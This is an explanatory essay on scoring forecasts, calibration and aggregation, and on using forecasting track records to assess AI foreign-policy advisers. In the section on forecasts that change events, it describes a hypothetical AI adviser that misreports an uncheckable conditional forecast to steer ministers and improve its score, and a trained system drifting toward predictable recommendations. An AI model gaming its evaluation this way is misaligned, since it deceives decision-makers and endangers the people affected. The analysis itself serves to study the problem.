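# Can forecasting track records validate AI advisers on foreign policy?

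## What an AI foreign-policy adviser is asked, and how forecasts are scored

An AI foreign-policy adviser is an AI system that a government or an analyst asks what a state should do, or what will happen if it acts. Today it is nearly always a large language model with access to search and documents. There is no agreed way to check how well such a system does this. One possible method comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to world events in advance and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, competed from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It identified a small group of volunteers, the superforecasters, who predicted world events much better than the other participants and continued to do so from year to year.

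AI systems can take the same kind of test, and on some versions they now score about as well as the superforecasters. People disagree about whether such a score qualifies a system to give advice. A single example of a request for advice makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### The warning case

Suppose a government learns that its neighbour is moving troops towards their shared border. Its intelligence service thinks an attack within 90 days is possible. Ministers are considering a public warning that names the neighbour and promises serious consequences if it attacks. The warning might deter the neighbour. It might also make it harder for a leader who was bluffing to back down, frighten investors, and make the government look foolish if nothing happens. An official asks an AI adviser whether to issue the warning.

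A fluent reply would run to a few paragraphs and mix together several kinds of statement that need quite different checks.

| Part of the advice | In the warning case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | Will the neighbour attack within 90 days? | The event itself, by day 90 |
| Conditional forecast | If the government warns, will the neighbour attack? | The same event, but only if the government does warn |
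| Causal forecast | Would the neighbour attack less readily because of the warning? | No single event |
| List of options | What could the government do besides warning or keeping silent? | No event |
| Judgment of values | How much panic and embarrassment is a lower risk of war worth? | No event |

The plain forecast is the easiest to check, but it includes a guess about the government's own behaviour. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of attack at 20% if the government issues a warning and 40% if it stays silent, and thinks ministers are equally likely to do either. Its plain forecast is then 30%. That number would be good enough for a foreign investor, but it is of little use to the ministers, who need the 20% and the 40% separately to choose between a warning and silence.

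Those two numbers are conditional forecasts, and only one of them can be tested. If the government warns, the 20% can be compared with what happens over the next 90 days, but the 40% can never be checked. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can occur, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that cannot.

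A causal forecast predicts the effect of the warning, which may differ from what usually accompanies warnings. Governments often warn because their intelligence is alarming, so attacks may follow warnings quite often even if the warnings prevent some of them. Observing the effect directly would require seeing the same 90 days both with and without the warning.

An adviser asked for a list of options could suggest a private message through a third country, a quiet reinforcement of the border, or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Each of these can become a conditional forecast, but if the list leaves out the best option, nothing that happens later will reveal the omission.

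Researchers can still measure which options a system prefers. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave language models 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team varied the countries in the scenarios and collected 66,473 answers. When the only choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%. Those models are now long out of date, but such a test still can't show a government which of two advisers leans the right way, only that they lean differently, because the scenarios are hypothetical and have no real outcomes to check the answers against.

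That leaves values, which would stay open even if every forecast were perfect. Let p₀ be the chance of attack after silence and p₁ the chance if the government warns, both read causally. Let L be the harm an attack would do and C the cost of the warning itself, in panic, lost investment and lost face. On the simplest accounting, the warning is worth issuing when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

If the warning cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, ministers should issue it as long as an attack would be more than five times as bad as the warning's side effects. Hardly anyone would doubt that it would be. If the warning cuts the risk by only half a percentage point, an attack has to be more than 200 times as bad, and reasonable ministers could disagree about whether it is. An adviser that simply recommends a warning is assuming the ratio is high enough, even if its answer never mentions the ratio.

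### What governments already use

Governments have begun using AI in foreign policy, though most of what they have published describes tools for drafting, searching and sorting. The US State Department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees, with 98% adoption across its posts abroad, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project. MeriTalk, a trade publication, gives the tool's name as StateChat and dates those figures to June 2026. Diplomats use it for research and drafting, and much of the drafting is for cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. The department's staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023.

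The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has brought AI closer to the decision itself. Its January 2026 announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists a project called Agent Network that covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It also lists Project Grant, which is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Deterrence is also the subject of the warning case, and the announcement does not explain how anyone would tell whether the pressure had worked. Agent Network followed in June. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within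 seconds", while commanders keep every decision. The software therefore drafts the list of options, which is the part of advice that is hardest to check against events. An earlier contract, Thunderforge, was to bring language models and simulated wargames to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, for uses that include "strategic assessment", as Defense One (2025) reported from the department's statement.

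Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare their drafts with the agency's standards, but "won't do the thinking". He also said that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in the previous year (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and many of them are forecasts stated in words, such as that an attack is "likely" or "very unlikely".

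A few governments describe AI in a role closer to that of an adviser. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, to analyse the cabinet's decisions in real time and give technical advice (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). Its remit covers all of government and includes foreign policy only by implication. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations, and that one can ask it what a diplomatic agreement might look like and then how to make the text better reflect Russia's position (APN, *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, 2026). He spoke in general terms and did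 not describe a particular negotiation. The British Foreign Office describes a more limited use. Its minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament in a written answer in April 2026 that staff use AI for administration, research and filling in templates, but that the tools "are not used to draft policy advice" (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

The figures these bodies publish are about use. The State Department's tool saves its users an average of two hours a week, and 96% of them would recommend it to a colleague. More than 1.6 million people in the Department of War have used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to the department's AI office, CDAO (2026). These figures don't measure how often the content was right, a gap that a forecasting record might fill.

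### Writing a question that an event can settle

Before anyone can score even the plain forecast, somebody has to fix what will count as an attack. Forecasters call this text the resolution criteria. It lays down in advance what makes the answer Yes or No, by what date, and on whose word. Here is a bad version of the question:

> Will the neighbour attack us soon?

"Soon" could be a week or a year. "Attack" might cover a shell landing on a border post, a drone that strayed, soldiers without insignia, or a virus in the power grid. And the question leaves open who decides, when the government that issued the warning has its own reasons for preferring one answer. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could give 15% and 60% and both be sincere. A better version would read:

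> Between 1 March and 29 May 2027 (UTC), will the neighbour's armed forces kill at least ten people by firing on, bombing or entering the government's internationally recognised land territory? The question resolves Yes if at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse report by 12 June 2027 that this happened and attribute it to the neighbour's armed forces, and No otherwise. Cyberattacks and clashes at sea do not count.

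That question is precise enough that two people who otherwise disagree should resolve it the same way. But its criteria can miss events that matter greatly to the government concerned. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 would probably have resolved No, because it was nearly bloodless and the soldiers who carried it out wore no insignia and belonged, according to Moscow at the time, to local self-defence groups.

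The conditional forecast also needs a definition of a warning, because only some of ministers' statements about hostile neighbours are warnings. The question could count a statement only if the head of government makes it publicly by 7 March, names the neighbour and promises consequences for an attack. If there is no such statement by then, the organisers cancel the question and nobody receives a score.

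### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring also needs a number. American analytic standards tie the word "likely" to a range of 55% to 80%, and a forecaster at the bottom of that range has made a rather different claim from one at the top. Once there is a number, the commonest score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write f for the probability given to the event, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then, for one question,

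Brier score = (f − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. An adviser that gives 30% to an attack scores 0.09 if the attack never comes and 0.49 if it does. Perfect foresight scores 0, total certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. The formula takes no interest in where the probability came from, whether one person, one model, or a combination of many forecasts.

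The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

log score = ln(f) if the event happens, ln(1 − f) if it does not

It is zero for perfect foresight and negative otherwise, so scores nearer zero are better. The two rules part company over confident mistakes. Suppose the attack does come:

| Probability given to the attack | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
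| 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score gives almost the same result to an adviser that put the chance of an attack at 1% and one that put it at 0.1%. That tenfold difference could matter to a government deciding whether to call up reservists, and the log score reflects it clearly if the attack happens. But the log score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens, and no later forecasts can make up for it. Tournaments that use the log score therefore generally stop forecasters from entering 0% or 100%.

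Published Brier scores differ in sign and scale. Mathematical papers often treat a score as a reward, so that higher is better, and Boeken and colleagues accordingly write the Brier score as −(f − o)². Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors on every possible answer. For a Yes/No question, the errors on Yes and No are the same size, so the total is twice the squared error on Yes alone. The Good Judgment Project published its scores in that form, which runs from 0 to 2, while ForecastBench, a running test that compares language models with human forecasters, uses the 0 to 1 form. Always forecasting 50% therefore scores 0.25 on ForecastBench but 0.5 in the Good Judgment Project's papers, where 0.25 is quite respectable. Comparing the two requires halving the Good Judgment Project's scores, and the comparison is fair only if the questions were equally hard.

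### Why honesty pays under these rules

Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of attack is 70%. If they report 70%, they expect to score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

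If they try to look decisive and report 90%, they expect

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

so the bravado costs them 0.04. The general rule takes two lines. Let p be the belief and q the report. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected score that comes from uncertainty about the future, and no choice of report changes it. The term (q − p)², the squared gap between report and belief, is the penalty for misreporting. Here it is 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. Understating confidence is penalized as much as overstating it by the same amount, so a report of 50%, which is also 0.2 away from the belief, also has an expected score of 0.25.

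Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% and a better, lower score of 0.30 by reporting 100%. Under the log score, where higher is better, the same forecaster does better by reporting honestly, expecting about −0.61 with 70% and about −0.76 with 90%.

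Proper scoring rules matter for AI advisers because developers can train models directly on the scores. A proper rule removes one reason for a forecaster to report a probability other than the one it believes. It does not by itself make the forecaster accurate, since a forecaster can sincerely report 70% and still be badly informed.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score does not distinguish between two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. For example, three advisers might each answer the same 100 questions about possible attacks, 20 of which end in Yes.

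| Adviser | Probabilities given | What happened | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on all 100 questions | 20 attacks | Perfect | None | 0.160 |
| B | 80% on 20 questions, 5% on the other 80 | 16 attacks among the 20, 4 among the 80 | Perfect | Strong | 0.070 |
| C | 50% on the same 20 questions, 30% on the other 80 | 16 attacks among the 20, 4 among the 80 | Poor | As strong as B's | 0.138 |

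Adviser A bases its forecasts only on how often attacks happen. It is perfectly calibrated but useless to the government in the warning case, because it would give the same 20% whatever the neighbour was doing with its troops. Adviser C distinguishes a dangerous border from a quiet one as well as B does, but its forecasts are too close to the middle, so it scores only a little better than A.

C's error is easier to correct than A's. Once a government has enough of C's record, it can read every 50% as 80% and every 30% as 5%, which makes C as good as B. The same kind of correction can't help A, because A doesn't distinguish between cases. A claim that a system is "well calibrated" is a weak recommendation on its own, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on questions with rare outcomes by repeating the historical frequency.

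### When the forecast changes the event

All the calculations so far assume that the forecast does not affect the event. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which requires that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence what happens. A volunteer in a forecasting tournament easily meets the condition, because armies don't change their plans in response to a volunteer's forecast. An adviser to ministers is meant to influence what they do, so it breaks the condition whenever it succeeds.

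In the extreme case, no plain forecast can be correct. Suppose ministers issue a warning whenever the adviser puts the chance of an attack above 50%, and the attack always happens unless they do. Then any forecast above 50% leads to peace and any other forecast leads to war, so every possible forecast turns out wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a Covid-19 example with the same structure, in which a forecast of rising cases leads a government to impose the distancing that keeps cases down. Judged on its plain forecasts, such an adviser would look like a failure in exactly the cases where it had been most useful.

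Conditional forecasts remove that paradox. The adviser in the extreme case can report a 100% chance of attack if the ministers stay silent and 0% if they issue a warning. Both forecasts are right whatever the ministers do, as long as the forecasts affect the neighbour only through that choice. A leaked assessment that frightened the neighbour directly would break this condition.

Yet recovering the correct answer does not restore the incentive to be honest, as a graver version of the warning case shows. Suppose the true chance of attack is 90% after silence and 40% after a warning, and ministers will pick whichever course the adviser rates as safer. An honest adviser reports 90% and 40%, so the ministers warn. The adviser's expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, nearly as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Now suppose the adviser instead reports 90% after silence and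 95% after a warning. The ministers stay silent, the chance of attack is 90%, and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody can check the false forecast against an outcome, because it concerned the course that the ministers did not take.

A system trained on its own scores in such a setting could drift, without planning to, towards recommending whichever policy has the more predictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail quite generally once forecasts can influence outcomes. One remedy they propose is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled proper score. In the warning case, the adviser would then lose reward if the neighbour attacked, so it would no longer benefit from the lie. But before scoring the adviser, the government would have to specify the loss from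 an attack and the cost of a warning, L and C in the earlier formula.

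## The case for judging advisers by their forecasting record

Suppose one adviser in the warning case tells ministers that a public warning might restrain the neighbour, and another says it could provoke an attack. Both are experienced and speak well. Whatever happens over the next 90 days, each can go on believing they were right, because "might" and "could" fit any outcome. Supporters of scoring argue that unless advisers state probabilities and somebody checks them against events, ministers have no good way to tell an adviser who understands the neighbour from one who only sounds as if they do.

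The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, has worked on the problem of judging forecasters since the 1980s. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. They add that forecasters whose predictions fail have two familiar excuses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen later. If a neighbouring country doesn't attack when an adviser predicted it would, the adviser could say that its generals were hours from giving the order or that they are waiting for the autumn. Either excuse might be true, so one failure proves little. But a tournament makes rival forecasters give numerical probabilities on the same questions, and those who keep losing need a separate excuse for each failure.

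Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, wanted the same discipline for public policy. Advocates on each side of a debate would specify in advance what their policy should achieve and what evidence would make them admit they were wrong, and somebody would track their accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock conceded that it would be very hard to find an arbiter whom partisans trusted, but complained that most organisations didn't even try. They recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the US army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless, and his superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

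American intelligence agencies do not systematically score their estimates either, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. That can hurt the agencies as much as it protects them, because critics tend to judge analysts by a few notorious failures, and without scores nobody can show whether those failures are typical.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

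Tetlock's first large test of expert advisers ran for almost twenty years, and he published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

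Tetlock then compared the experts with random guessing and with a simple algorithm that always predicted more of the same. The average expert did only slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than the algorithm, while more formal statistical models beat every group of humans. The experts were also overconfident. When they were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

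Style of thinking separated the better experts from the worse ones, while qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information did not. Tetlock borrowed his names for two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explained most events through one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did worse than guessing, while foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than the extrapolation algorithm, though not by much. Television producers prefer hedgehogs, Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), because a confident story about a coming coup makes a better programme than a careful account of why a coup is unlikely.

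The common summary of the book, that experts know no more than chimpanzees, overstates the study's findings. The experts beat a group of undergraduates. The study also did not compare them with talented amateurs, because its so-called dilettantes were experts forecasting outside their own fields. Tetlock had to promise the participants anonymity, so they had little to gain from a good score, and no named expert lost a reputation. The results discredited the assumption that seniority and confidence are signs of accuracy. Tetlock has never held that experts are useless. In the same interview he called them very good at posing questions and sketching options, which is the part of the advice in the warning case that no event can prove right or wrong.

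### The IARPA tournament

IARPA then paid for a test of whether anyone could do better. Its tournament, ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation), began in 2011 with five research groups. All five forecast the same questions and received a Brier score for each day a question stayed open. The intelligence community chose the questions, which covered topics such as the price of oil, clashes in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe.

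The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament. During the first two years, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That method beat the simple average of the project's control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60%, and the other research groups by 40%. In this literature, such percentages generally refer to reductions in Brier score.

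The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, so its results are stronger evidence than a ranking of forecasters would be. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, with 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The team started with 2,246 volunteers, who were not representative of the public: all had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American and male. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Others worked in online teams, where they shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

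At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives the second-year results for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are half the published ones. This conversion is exact only for Yes/No questions, which were the majority.

| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
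|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as people working alone were in the last. Forty-five minutes of training made solo forecasters roughly a tenth more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them collaborate each improved accuracy by about 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over a plain average.

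### How long the superforecasters stayed ahead

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of forecasters held their accuracy two years in a row. Several experts whom the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had only been lucky in the first. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so who would have done so by pure luck. Still, a government that chose its advisers on last year's scores would have to drop nearly a third of them this year.

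The experiments don't establish how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. The researchers randomly assigned people to training and to ordinary teams, but they didn't split the top performers into an elite group and a comparison group that carried on as before. The superforecasters got good colleagues and a flattering title at the same time, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Some of them may have fallen back towards the average while better teamwork hid the decline. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing whether ordinary forecasters also improve when given an encouraging label.

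Other evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) followed 743 of the participants through more than 150,000 forecasts and found that their performance was surprisingly consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, frequent updating and time spent thinking about forecasts all predicted accuracy.

Skilled forecasters can still do badly on a particular question. In September 2011 forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best started at about 20%, which matched the past frequency of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question (again halving the published figure), worse than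 the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, so a government that judged its advisers on that question alone would have dismissed the better ones.

### Combining five forecasts into one

Much of the Good Judgment Project's advantage came from aggregation, the arithmetic that combined individual answers. Suppose five forecasters put the chance that the neighbour will attack within 90 days at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

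The simplest robust method is to take the median, or middle value, which is 20%. If the most sceptical forecaster had answered 0.1% instead of 5%, the median would still be 20%. This protects the result from a careless answer, but it also ignores information if the sceptic has a good reason for the lower number.

A second method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

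| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.85 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.41 |
| Average | | −1.56 |

Converting −1.56 back gives odds of about 0.21 and a probability of 0.21/1.21, or 17.4%. The plain average of the five forecasts is 21%. The log-odds method gives a lower figure because a drop from 10% to 5% roughly halves the odds, so it counts for more than a drop from 40% to 35%.

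The third step, extremising, pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. It multiplies the average log-odds by a number a greater than 1, which is the same as applying the formula

extremised forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

to the pooled probability p. With a = 1.5, the log-odds become −2.33 and the forecast falls from 17.4% to 8.8%.

Extremising can be justified even though only one of the five forecasters went below 10%, because each of them may hold a different piece of the evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each gets a separate clue that justifies moving to 70%, someone who had both clues and knew they were independent should be at about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, and extremising corrects for that by moving the average further from 50%. The correction would be a mistake if all five forecasters had read the same newspaper article, because then they would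 have only one clue between them.

Extremising the forecast from 17.4% to 8.8% also makes the score depend more on the outcome. If the attack does not come, the Brier score improves from 0.030 to 0.008, but if it does, the score worsens from 0.68 to 0.83. The expected score worsens with the forecast's distance from the true probability, so the extremised forecast is better only if the true chance of attack is below about 13%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

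The project's best algorithms also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, rebuilt a version of this method using 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 questions. It used only the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, gave the least accurate forecaster a tenth of the weight of the most accurate, and set a at 1.5. Martin expected more elaborate machine-learning models to beat it, but none did. The method's pooled forecast for an event that happened was higher than its pooled forecast for one that didn't in 98.5% of comparisons. That figure includes forecasts from the last days before a question closed, when the answer is often nearly obvious.

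A pooled forecast's track record reflects both the group and the formula that combines its members' forecasts, so a minister who asked one member for advice would get something less accurate.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they did about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. David Ignatius made the claim public in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, citing a participant in the project.

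The study that people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues wrote it up in 2015 but did not formally publish it. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Analysts had forecast them on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the probability. The best of the Good Judgment Project's methods had an error 34.7% lower than the market's, about 0.15 against 0.23.

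The column cannot have rested on those results, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when it appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler make this point in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, so they have no obvious motive to weaken the claim. They also correct the part about superforecasters. The winning method pooled forecasts from the project's ordinary volunteers and its superforecasters. The company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and it admits that its own website had added to the confusion.

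The strongest doubts are about how the forecasts were combined, and come from *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a research consultancy's review posted under screen names. The analysts used a market with few traders, while a formula weighted the volunteers' forecasts and pushed them towards 0 or 100%. The gap mostly disappeared when the review compared similar methods. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method from about twenty after seeing the results, though they replied that several of the others came within 2% of it.

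It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on these questions. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on the subject, noted in a comment on the review that intelligence analysts specialise. A specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work.

The evidence still shows that well-aggregated forecasts from volunteers with public information were more accurate than those from a thinly traded prediction market of analysts with access to secrets. That remains surprising, and it gives agencies good reason to try better ways of combining forecasts. It doesn't show that a superforecaster would forecast more accurately than the analyst responsible for a neighbouring country's army.

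Agencies rarely advise ministers through a market. They write reports, and someone must translate a report's words into numbers before it can be scored. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had analysts read intelligence reports, estimate the probabilities the reports implied, and give their own. The analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, but reading the reports did not, on average, improve their accuracy. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, replied in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the analysts' estimates of what a report implied closely followed their own opinions. The method may therefore have measured the analysts' accuracy more than the reports'.

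### When an intelligence unit's own forecasts get a score

Mandel had already run a cleaner test, using forecasts with numerical probabilities. The Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat included these probabilities in the internal versions of its reports and removed them before the reports went to readers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes took 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011, and asked outside experts to determine what had happened.

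The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and had an average Brier score of 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into the abilities described earlier:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would score 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. Measured by discrimination, their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts.

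When the Canadian analysts were miscalibrated, they were too cautious, especially on important questions. Extremising their forecasts with a = 2.2 cut their average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, using the analysts' existing scale, changed every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%. The log score would give an infinite penalty if even one of those new 100% forecasts proved wrong. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

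Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may partly explain why their results differ from Tetlock's. His experts answered anonymously, whereas the analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and colleagues. The analysts' questions may also have been easier, since the analysts chose what to forecast and no tournament team faced the same list. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration and discrimination, and no evidence that easy topics explained them.

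The Brier score excludes about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because they were too vague for the outside experts to settle. Including them with intermediate outcomes would raise the score to 0.090. The researchers also excluded conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, so even this unusually thorough scorecard doesn't cover statements such as "if the government warns, the neighbour will attack".

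### Superforecasters against domain experts

Few studies test forecasters and subject experts on the same questions. A 2022 review by technicalities and colleagues found only one that properly compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, the forecasters were about 3% better.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since added a larger comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, had 169 superforecasters and domain experts answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which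 is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both scored far better than a sample of the educated public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Although the two groups were equally accurate overall, each was closer on different topics. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level. Across four such benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters were closer on the cost of green hydrogen, though both groups were too optimistic.

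Neither group beat two trivial algorithms on average, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favours an algorithm that predicts little change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

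These scores would be less useful to a ministry that wanted advice on the distant future. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought catastrophes were by 2100, so it gave no reason to prefer the more alarmed forecasters or the less alarmed ones.

### From human records to an AI adviser

The argument for scoring applies quite directly to machines. Language models, like the experts Tetlock calls hedgehogs, write fluently about any foreign crisis. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) notes that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification. He describes Tetlock's remedy, which is to ask them questions that nobody can answer yet. The best AI systems now score within a fraction of a point of the superforecasters on one such test.

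The human evidence also gives some idea of how long the record has to be. Suppose each of many possible attacks has a 20% chance of happening. One adviser always says 20%, and the other always says 30%. When an attack fails to happen, the first adviser's Brier score is better by 0.05, and when one does happen, the second's is better by 0.15. The first adviser's average lead is therefore

0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question

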